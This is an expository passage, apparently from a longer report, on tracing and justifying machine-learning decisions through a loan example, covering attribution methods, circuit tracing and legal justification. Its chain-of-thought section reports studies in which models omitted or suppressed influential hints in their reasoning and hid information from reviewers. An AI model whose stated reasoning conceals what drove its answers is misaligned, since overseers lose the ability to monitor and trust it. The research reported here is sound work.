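Some behaviours have no correct answer from which to calculate a loss. For these, Bergson can have the model write several answers, use a second language model to rate how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and trace the ratings back to the training data. Jaburi and colleagues used this method in 2025 on a model that had learned to behave badly in general from narrow training data. Removing the examples it identified reduced the bad behaviour about as much as filtering the data with a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes more.

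*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge these methods by whether they improve decisions about what to train on, rather than by the retraining test, and that the methods' particular contribution is to explain why some data helps. The examples that influenced a model most in the past are not necessarily the ones it should see next. This standard suits a developer choosing data. The retraining test is more relevant to a borrower who wants to know whether her loan affected somebody else, since she isn't deciding what to train on.

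Other tests measure whether a method finds a known source. In *DataDignity* (2026), researchers trained language models further on invented articles, asked questions whose answers appeared only there, and checked which article each method named. They also added misleading articles that should never count as the source. Because the facts are invented, the model cannot have learned them earlier. But a method can pass by recognising which article contains the answer, without measuring how training on it changed the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) separates this kind of test from retraining, and finds that repeated information and distracting text, both common in real training data, make the methods less accurate.

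### Searching the training data for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the training data for text identical to parts of the model's output, instead of using gradients. It works with OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all of the models' training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds.

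The search is fast because the developers sort the data in advance. They take the stretch of text starting at each position in the data and arrange these stretches in order, like entries in a dictionary. To look up a phrase, the software goes to the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats the process on that half. It needs about 42 such steps to search 4.6 trillion entries. For each position in the model's answer, one lookup finds the longest passage starting there that also appears in the training data.

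OLMoTrace then discards passages that lie inside longer ones and keeps the rarest. It estimates a passage's rarity by multiplying its tokens' frequencies, so long passages with unusual words rank as rarest. It keeps 23 passages for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the test. It collects up to ten documents for each passage and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that measures how many words two texts share and gives more weight to rare words.

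In one of the published examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The software highlighted the words and showed documents containing them, usually with a link to the original web page. In another, OLMo solved a mathematics competition problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the data from the last stage of training. OLMo may have memorised the line, but it could also have learned to calculate and produced the same line that way.

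Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true. A match shows only that the words are in the training data. Liu and colleagues also assume that documents with matching text are likely to have influenced the answer. Quirke and colleagues, however, cite several studies to argue that similar wording or meaning is usually a poor guide to influence. For example, a sentence about the Space Needle might appear on ten web pages, but OLMo might have learned the fact from hundreds of others that phrase it differently.

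The documents are not always relevant to the answer, either. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated their relevance from 0 to 3. The highest-ranked document averaged 1.82, and the first five averaged 1.50. Its ratings mostly agreed with those of a human expert in an earlier round.

Small changes to the wording can make the search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did better than a rival method on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom included a renamed variable, but much worse on fragments longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match and left short pieces that appear in many documents. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that a model produced something original.

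### Attribution graphs

To see how the network combined Maria's income, debts and loan term, researchers have to look at the computation inside the model, because even a perfect list of influential loans would not show this. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), traces the computation in language models with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that lead from a prompt to one token of the answer.

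The models that Ameisen and colleagues studied have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process the information at each token. The units in the MLP layers are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for these layers, made up of millions of features. A feature is a unit that is inactive most of the time and often responds to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. They trained the features to reproduce the original layers' outputs, with a penalty for having many features active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones.

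The replacement only approximates the original model. For a small research model with 18 layers, the replacement with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. The reconstruction error was about 22% by their measure.

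To study one prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and add "error nodes" that supply the part of each layer's output the replacement model misses. The adjusted replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it does not show that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the activity of the first multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a strength of 0.6, so the edge has a weight of 1.2. If the only other edge into "Texas" has a weight of −0.3, the total input to "Texas" is 0.9. A short prompt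 can produce millions of edges, so software removes those with little effect on the answer. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour the graph accounts for by about 20%. People then label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group similar ones together.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, one path led from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and another led from "capital" to "Austin" through a group of features that favour naming a capital. The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", but the path through "Texas" suggested that the model had worked out the state as an intermediate step and had not only recalled a familiar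 sentence.

They tested the idea by changing the original model's internal activity while it processed the prompt. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Finally, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That result is difficult to explain unless the state features help determine the answer.

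Tests like this can also reveal gaps in an explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

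Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they report that they mainly published the successes. The estimate does not measure the graphs' accuracy. Even the successful graphs cover a small part of what the model does. Each graph concerns a single token, so tracing every token in a 300-word letter would require hundreds of graphs.

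More systematic tests gave mixed results. In one, the researchers used the graphs to predict how much suppressing one feature would affect another, and the predicted and actual rankings of these effects had a correlation of 0.72. In another, they made the same change to the replacement model and the original model. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a short connection than for a long chain of connections.

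Some of the failures have known causes. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it cannot explain why the model attended to one token over another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, it picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt and to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that seem to respond to the correct option, and interventions showed that these affect the output, but the explanation of how they lead to B is largely conjecture. On a request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though an answer may depend on one feature suppressing another.

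The labels given to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled several when relying on text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it detects only a 6 and a 9 being added. Nobody can run every possible case of a behaviour such as refusal, so similar mistakes there could go unnoticed.

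Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and added this information to the graphs. This addresses the gap in the question about the war. Other researchers can build and test graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a free program that works on models that already have trained replacement features. They can set a feature to any value and see how the output changes, so an outsider with the model's weights can check a published graph.

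### Whether written reasoning is a trace

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before answering. If the bank used such a model to assess applications, Maria's file might contain a page of argument that ends in a refusal, which would be much easier to read than an attribution graph. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines such text as faithful to the extent that the written steps match the reasoning that actually produced the answer.

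A good way to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful is to influence its answer with something the experimenter controls. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues asked two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are not signs of faithfulness.

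In *Lie to Me*, the source of these figures, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, 300 on general academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science. It then answered each question six more times, each time with a different hint pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model itself had chosen it before, and a third that it came from an answer key obtained without permission. A fourth placed the answer in the question's metadata, and a fifth attributed it to an automated grader. The last added no text but moved the wrong answer to the top of the list.

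In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer after a hint in words. Claude Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the answer's dependence on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. It also varied widely by type of hint, from 79.4% for the stolen answer key to 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer.

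Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one for a model of the same name, but this does not show that models became more faithful between the two studies. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the company that provided access to the model may have updated it. The measured rate also depends heavily on the judge. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

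Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so a model whose answers vary between runs could also have switched to the suggested answer by chance. Leaving the hint out of the reasoning would then be accurate, but the study would count the reasoning as unfaithful. Young reduced this risk by having the models always choose their most likely token, but may not have removed it, because Zhang and Chu found that rounding differences can still change a model's output.

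The final answers mentioned the hint less often than the reasoning before them, about 28.6% of the time compared with about 87.5% in a rougher keyword count. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning and none of its answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. Some of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that the instructions asked the model to select one option, not to justify it. Either way, a customer who sees only the final letter would miss much of what an auditor could find in the stored reasoning.

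The results also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such influences significantly more often than ordinary language models do.

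*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found unfaithful reasoning even on standard questions, without planted hints or any other attempt to mislead the model. One sign is that a model contradicts itself by giving the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument each time. Suppose the bank's model says "yes" when asked whether Maria's risk is above Daniel's, and "yes" again when asked whether his is above hers. Each argument may seem sensible alone, but they cannot both be the basis for a consistent judgment.

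Researchers use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They can also change the reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes and rephrased it. The effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors and examines what the model writes next. If the model continues from the error, the text is part of how it reaches the answer. If it reaches the same answer anyway, the text may have little effect, or the model may have noticed the error. The paper finds that task difficulty affects how much the answer depends on the reasoning, so a bank shouldn't assume that a result from one task applies to another.

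*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test the bank could run without access to the weights. Suppose the model refuses Maria and its reasoning gives the five-year term as the decisive factor. The bank can change only the term, to three years, and run the model again. If the model still refuses her, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The paper suggests that developers could also use such tests in training, by rewarding a model when it passes.

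Young cites research in which models hid information in their written reasoning, so a reviewer can't take unremarkable text as proof that nothing is wrong. Young also cites Baker and colleagues' argument that the reasoning can still be very useful for monitoring, even if it does not match the computation exactly. The experiments are compatible with both points. A reviewer has good reason to investigate if the text mentions a stolen answer key, but learns much less if it doesn't.

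### Records and hypotheses

A stored chain of thought is a record of the words a model produced before its answer, but the claim that those words explain the answer is a hypothesis. Each of the other methods similarly combines a record with a claim that only an experiment can support.

| Method | What is on record | Hypothesis | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions and TracInCP | The training data and the saved weights | This example changed the output | Train again without the example, using the same seed |
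| OLMoTrace | The words appear in the training data | The model learned the words from this document | Train again without the document and its copies |
| Attribution graphs | The features active in the replacement model | The original model takes the same steps | Change those features in the original model |
| Written reasoning | The words produced before the answer | The stated reasons determined the answer | Change a stated reason in the prompt, or the reasoning itself, and run the model again |

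The bank's log should record only the entries in the second column as facts. If an engineer writes that loan 48,213 raised Maria's score, the engineer should also record the method, the checkpoints and the result of any retraining, so that readers don't mistake an estimate for an observation.

These tests require different kinds of access. The bank can retrain its own small network without each of the 20 highest-scoring loans in 40 minutes. If it rents a language model over the internet, it usually has neither the training data nor the weights, so it can only change the prompt and compare the answers. Even this requires the supplier to keep the same version of the model available.

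## How justification differs from explanation

Suppose the bank shortens the term on Maria's application, runs version 7 again and establishes that the five-year term led to her refusal. It still has not shown that it should refuse people for wanting five-year loans. Henin and Le Métayer argued in *Beyond Explainability* that explanations differ in kind from justifications, and that explaining algorithmic decisions is not enough to make them legitimate. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) developed the distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. Brandes (2026) summarises it in *Record Sufficiency*: an explanation describes how a decision came about, and a justification gives reasons that make the decision acceptable.

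A decision is acceptable only by some standard from outside the model, such as a law, a professional rule or the bank's lending policy. Nothing in the network's 3,457 weights makes 0.25 the right threshold. Henin and Le Métayer also designed a program, Algocate, that generates evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because somebody has to write out all the norms in formal logic and rank the arguments by strength.

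Some writers separate justification from explanation less sharply. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which must also show why the decision was right. Muralidharan and Savulescu want algorithms to help people understand why the algorithms' decisions are correct, and argue that this serves fairness and trust better than openness about how the algorithms work. Whether a justification needs an explanation depends on the standard the decision must meet. Suppose the law forbids lending to minors, and the network refuses a 17-year-old because of the length of his loan. The refusal complies with that law, even though his age did not affect the score. But a rule against refusing people because of their ethnicity concerns the cause of the refusal, so the bank must know something about what led to the score to show that it obeyed the rule.

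### One decision, the design and the deployment

The bank may have to justify its refusal of Maria, its design of the network, or its use of the network on applicants in general. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve the word "justification" for the use of a model on everyone it might affect, but they note that other philosophers also require reasons for the particular decision. A bank needs both, because a good model can make an unacceptable decision. Refusing Daniel was wrong even if version 7 was the best network available, because his recorded income was a thousandth of his real one. A badly designed network might also refuse a very large loan to somebody with no income, which would be right under any sensible lending policy.

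To justify the design, the bank has to defend choices people made before training, such as the inputs, the threshold and the label. Huang and Grote discuss several notorious labels that stood in for something nobody could measure directly. For example, developers used health costs to measure health needs, although a patient can need care without having had high costs. A network trained on health costs may predict them very accurately and still be unsuitable for deciding who needs care.

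Deploying even a well-designed model requires further justification. The bank tested its network on personal loans, so those tests would not justify using it for mortgages. The standard of justification also depends on who is using the model. Huang and Grote expect a public institution to defend its rules with principles that citizens share, whereas a job applicant might ask a private employer whether its model performs equally well for different groups and protects privacy.

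An explanation of Maria's score would leave most of these questions open. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) quotes a list of what a justification should include. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, has endorsed the list. It covers the data used, how the decision-maker built the profile and how it used the profile in the decision. It also includes why the data are pertinent and why the profile is relevant. Only people can supply those last two answers, because people chose the network's inputs and purpose.

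### A discriminatory refusal with an accurate explanation

An explanation describes what produced an output, but whether the output is acceptable depends on a norm, and often on facts about the world that played no part in producing it. Even a complete and accurate explanation may therefore not be enough to justify a decision.

Suppose the bank had included ethnicity among the network's inputs. It refuses an applicant called Leila, whose estimate is 0.28, and sends her a letter explaining that her ethnicity raised the estimate from 0.22. The bank has checked this by changing only her ethnicity and running the network again. The explanation is true, but in many countries the refusal would be illegal.

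If the letter named the length of the loan instead of ethnicity, it would be much like the one Maria should receive. The two explanations would be equally accurate and have the same form, but only the refusal based on the loan's length could be acceptable. That difference depends on a norm about which facts a lender may count against applicants, and neither letter states it. Readers may not notice that the norm is missing when the stated factor is debt or income, because they supply it themselves.

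The refusal would be unacceptable even if ethnicity did help predict default in the bank's data, as it could if past discrimination left some groups poorer. Freiesleben and colleagues also accept that a model can discriminate by using a protected attribute that predicts the outcome. They warn that deleting the attribute often fails to solve the problem because other inputs can stand in for it.

Leila's letter is still valuable because it gives her the evidence she needs to challenge the refusal. An explanation can show that a proposed justification fails, even though it cannot replace a justification.

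In other cases the explanation does not even reveal that there is a problem. Huang and Grote describe Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. An accurate explanation might be that he would have got an interview with a better test score. To show discrimination, he also had to establish that his illness had lowered his score and that it was irrelevant to how well he would do the job. The evidence that it was irrelevant was in reports from his previous jobs, which no explanation of the hiring software would mention.

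### Can testing replace explanation?

An explanation may also be unnecessary for justification. According to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not anyone understands the process. Durán and Formanek developed a version of this view for computer simulations. London made a related argument about medicine, where doctors have good reason to prescribe drugs that work in trials even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work.

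The same reasoning applies to the bank's network, which was wrong on 7% of 20,000 test loans. The standard error of that figure is √(0.07 × 0.93 / 20,000), or about 0.18 percentage points. If future applicants resemble the test borrowers, the true error rate is very probably between 6.6% and 7.4%. Calculating this doesn't require understanding the network's weights. Huang and Grote explain that reliability depends on the model's overall record, so its opacity is irrelevant to this kind of justification. They add that most applicants could not assess the evidence. Experts have to produce it, and the public is entitled to an assurance that it exists and meets proper standards.

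The estimate depends on future applicants resembling the test borrowers. The bank has no outcomes for people it turned away, so the test provides little evidence about applicants the bank's staff would have refused. The test also does not show that 7% is good enough, given that approving everybody would do almost as well.

Huang and Grote treat reliability as a precondition for moral justification, since an unreliable model can hardly be fair, but not as a substitute for it. A network that used Leila's ethnicity could have an excellent test record and still be unfair. Reliabilism is therefore a good reply to the claim that people can never justify using a model they cannot explain, but it does not show that good test results are all the justification a decision needs.

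### Accurate networks that learned the wrong conditions

A high test score can also hide a serious fault. In 1993, Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital, and trained neural networks to decide who was eligible. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they could check whether the networks had learned them.

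Applicants had to meet six conditions. They had to be of pension age (60 for women and 65 for men), have paid at least four of their last five contributions, be married to the patient, not be absent from the UK, and have less than £3,000. They also had to live less than 50 miles away if the patient was staying in hospital, or at least 50 miles away if the patient was an outpatient. Each invented applicant had 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant numbers.

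Steging and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on 2,400 applicants, half of them eligible. They tested the networks on new applicants generated in the same way, then on two sets of 40,000 applicants each. Applicants in the first set met every condition except possibly the one about age and gender, and those in the second met every condition except possibly the one about distance. The researchers repeated the procedure 50 times and averaged the results.

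| Training data | Ordinary test | Age and gender test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 applicants | 98.9–99.0% | 50.5–53.2% | 50.0–50.1% |
| 50,000 applicants | 99.8% | 60.2–65.0% | 64.2–66.5% |
| 2,400, each ineligible applicant failing exactly one condition | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, each ineligible applicant failing exactly one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of network, and the last two rows give results for one of them. With 2,400 ordinary training examples, the networks were right about 99% of the time on the ordinary test but did no better than a coin toss on the distance test. On the test of age and gender, they did worse than a program that always answers "not eligible", which would be right 57.5% of the time.

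The ordinary test missed the fault because ineligible applicants in the 1993 data failed an average of 4.1 conditions each, so a network could catch nearly all of them without learning every condition. Four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of applicants correctly. Twenty times as much data of the same kind improved the special scores only modestly. Changing the data so that each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition helped much more, since the network then had to learn all six. In a simpler version with only two conditions and no irrelevant numbers, the networks learned both conditions well from either kind of data.

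The researchers also used a real law, the Dutch rules on when somebody who causes damage must pay for it. Their version has ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible cases. The networks with one and two hidden layers made no mistakes when trained on all of these cases. When trained on about 35% of them, the networks still scored 98–99% on an ordinary test, but they did badly on 16 cases in which the person should not have had to pay because the act could not be imputed to that person. The correct output for those cases is 0, but the network with three hidden layers gave 0.875 on average.

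Steging and colleagues interpret that average as a wrong decision in 87.5% of such cases. Their accuracy figures suggest a somewhat lower rate, between about half and three quarters, because the networks scored between 91% and 94% on 128 cases that included these 16, and all their mistakes were among the 16. Either way, networks with high overall scores had largely failed to learn an exception that protects people from having to pay.

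The experiments are strong evidence against relying on average accuracy alone. A 1% error rate is a different problem when the errors are scattered at random than when they include nearly everyone whose case depends on one condition. Someone wrongly granted or denied a benefit for that reason has grounds for complaint whatever the overall score. The networks could also do much worse if the mix of applicants changed, for example if people who failed several conditions stopped applying.

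A reliabilist can accept all this and still reject the need for explanation. Steging and colleagues found the faults by feeding in cases and checking the answers, without looking inside the networks. Their remedy was better data, followed by the same tests. The experiments therefore support more demanding tests, which a reliabilist can welcome. In lending, though, it is harder to know which tests to run. The researchers could test each condition separately because they had written the rules, but nobody has a list of the conditions that make a borrower repay. The bank can test the rules it has, such as its legal duties and its own policy, but may miss a false pattern that nobody thought to test for.

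### What feature importance and counterfactuals reveal

Explanations of individual decisions might help people find such errors. A feature-importance explanation estimates how much each input raised or lowered the output. One widely used method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula with one weight per input to the results. For Maria, the formula might add 0.03 to her estimate for each extra year of the loan and subtract 0.01 for each extra 100 of monthly income. The formula approximates the network only for applications close to hers.

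A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Software usually searches for the smallest such change. According to the formula above, a three-year loan would lower Maria's estimate from 0.31 to 0.25, low enough for the bank to approve the loan. The bank should confirm this by running the actual network.

Counterfactuals are popular because they are easy to produce and understand, and finding one doesn't require looking inside the model. They suit recourse, which means helping people get a different result next time. Recourse assumes that the decision was right. Contestability, by contrast, is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision with a real prospect of changing it. Huang and Grote define it more narrowly as providing information that gives the person a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision.

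Information is not always enough, and Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) add in *Conceptualising Contestability* that people need a way to challenge a decision and a process for reviewing it. They analysed 65 responses to the Australian government's proposed AI ethics framework and found agreement that contestability should protect individuals, but no agreement on what it is. Alfrink and colleagues extend contestability to the design of a system, before it has made decisions about anyone. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) raises the question of whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision. If the bank reviewed Maria's application by running version 7 on it again, the result would almost certainly be 0.31 again.

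Huang and Grote examine which errors a person could expose with a counterfactual. Discrimination is the most promising case. If Leila learns that the bank would have approved her if she were of another ethnicity, she has good grounds to challenge the decision. However, software designed for recourse would not show her this, because it searches for things that people can change. She might learn only that a smaller loan would have been approved, which is also true. Since several counterfactuals can be true at once, a lender can choose to disclose the harmless ones.

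Checking every forbidden factor also takes a lot of work, because factors can matter in combination. Huang and Grote imagine a model that would have selected an applicant for an interview if they were a white man, but not if they were only white or only a man. Three yes-or-no attributes give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

A person may also have grounds for a challenge if a generally sound pattern does not apply to them. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not have had this rating if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The explanation helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see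 why the pattern does not fit his case.

Counterfactuals are least efficient at exposing errors in the data. If the bank told Daniel that it would have approved him with a monthly income of 2,500, he would realise that something was wrong, because he earns 3,200. If it told him to ask for a smaller loan, he would learn nothing about the mistake. Huang and Grote recommend simply showing people the data held about them, which would let Daniel see immediately that his income was recorded as 3.2.

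Freiesleben and colleagues set a stricter standard by asking what evidence would be enough to overturn a decision. They note that a bank wants to know whether Maria would repay, but can infer from the facts it uses only how often people with those facts default. Judged by what the bank can infer, a decision is wrong if the true default rate for such people and the network's estimate fall on opposite sides of the bank's threshold.

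They prove that common explanations, even combined with correct intuitions about lending, establish only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved somebody almost identical to Maria. If the two ought to receive the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it might be the approval. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for more money lowers the estimated risk. If that is implausible, and LIME's formula fits the network well, some nearby estimates are inaccurate, but Maria's refusal might still be correct. The same limit applies to Anchors, which finds a rule, such as "term over four years", that keeps the decision the same for nearly all similar applications. Since most models make errors somewhere, a nearby error is weak evidence that any one person's decision is wrong.

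Instead, they recommend three kinds of evidence:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Suppose the bank trains ten networks in the same way, and seven refuse Maria while three approve her. If refusal is correct, three are wrong, and if approval is correct, seven are. A network chosen at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.
- **Incorrect data.** Daniel can prove his real income and ask the bank to run the network again. If the corrected score is below the threshold, the bank has no reason to maintain the refusal unless it doubts its own model.
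- **Relevant facts that the model did not use.** Maria might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. The bank's network has no input for this, so a person has to judge how much it reduces the risk.

The last two are convincing, but the first is weaker than it looks. The 30% is the chance of error before anyone knows which network the bank will use. It is not the chance that Maria's refusal is wrong, because if refusal is correct, version 7 is one of the seven networks that are right. The disagreement shows that her result depended on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to review it but not, by itself, a good reason to approve the loan.

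The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, and an error close to Maria's application might be enough for that. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave out discrimination, the case in which a counterfactual is most useful. Both papers recommend letting applicants try their own changes on the model. Huang and Grote would limit the number of attempts, because with enough answers somebody could copy the model or infer private information. They would also provide a case worker to help people choose which changes to test. This would cost more than sending one automatic explanation, but they regard such an explanation as inadequate on its own.

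### Reasons supplied afterwards

People can usually think of a respectable reason for a decision they have already made, and US courts have long distrusted such reasons when reviewing government agencies. According to Brandes's account, the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds in the record of that order. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), it directed judges to use the record that already existed rather than one assembled later in court. In a 2020 case against the Department of Homeland Security, it added that an agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not provide new ones. The Court argued that this makes agencies more accountable and spares challengers from having to respond to reasons that keep changing.

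These rules bind public agencies rather than banks, but a bank can invent reasons just as easily. Suppose a loan officer gives Maria a new reason in May, writing that her job seemed insecure, although nobody considered her job in March. If the bank instead runs LIME on version 7 in May, using the inputs it saved in March, it gets a later estimate of what affected the original score, and somebody else can check that estimate.

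Even an accurate estimate does not give the bank's reason for refusing her, because nobody at the bank weighed the length of her loan. The bank acted on its policy of refusing every application with a score above 0.25. To justify the refusal, it has to show why it was entitled to rely on that score and that threshold. It should have recorded those reasons when it adopted the policy. Brandes points out that a reader cannot tell an accurate record written later from a rationalisation.

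The 17-year-old whom the network refused because of his loan term is a harder case. His age is a good reason to refuse him, but it was not the bank's reason, so presenting it as the basis of the original decision would be misleading. The bank should make a new decision on the correct ground and tell him that it has done so.

The EU's Court of Justice treats an EU institution's failure to give adequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. By analogy, Maria could have a valid complaint about a letter without reasons even if the bank was right to refuse her. An auditor would have to address how much the law entitles her to know and how an outsider can test the record of a decision.

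### Who gets the blame

An explanation can also affect whom people hold responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations produced after a decision may shift blame from a system's designers to the system itself. The paper draws on the philosopher Scanlon, who sees blame as a response to the reasons behind a person's actions. If software appears to give its reasons, people may treat it as something they can blame.

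They also worry that blame could fall on the person affected. When the bank tells Maria that it would have approved a three-year loan, she may conclude that she was refused because she made a poor choice. But the bank chose the label, the inputs and the threshold, and she controlled none of them. Lima and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately exploit this false impression of control. Huang and Grote have a related concern that recourse leaves the applicant to make the changes, which is misleading if the decision was morally wrong.

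The evidence for the argument is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed algorithms for harmful decisions, including one in which they blamed bail software and human judges about equally. These studies show that people blame machines, whether or not the machines give explanations, but they do not establish that adding an explanation moves blame away from designers. The effect on applicants is also plausible but needs a direct test, such as showing people the same refusal with and without a counterfactual and asking who was responsible.

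A bank could reduce the risk by explaining its choices as well as the score. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people who want to contest a decision need to know the rationale as well as how the system works. A letter to Maria could state that the bank's lending committee set the threshold at 0.25, give the committee's reasons, and name someone who can review the refusal. She could then direct her challenge at the people who made those choices. The bank could present the full case for the model separately, for example in a diagram linking each claim to its evidence.

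Traceability, explanation and justification can each be present without the others, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Traced | Explained | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has logged every step behind a network's refusal, but cannot explain the score and never recorded why it chose the threshold | Yes | No | No |
| The consultant's decision tree refuses an applicant by readable rules, and nobody knows where the rules came from | No | Yes | No |
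| The bank refuses a 17-year-old because of his age, after losing all records of the network that first refused him | No | No, for the network's score | Yes, for the new decision, by the law on lending to minors |
| The bank has complete records of Leila's refusal and proves that her ethnicity caused it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fully logged and well-tested network flags unusual card payments, and staff phone the customer before blocking anything | Yes | No | Yes, by its test record and the low cost of a mistake |
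| An old letter refuses a loan by a published debt limit and gives the correct figures, but the bank has lost the program and its records | No | Yes | Yes, if the limit itself was reasonable |

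## How a machine learning process can be justified

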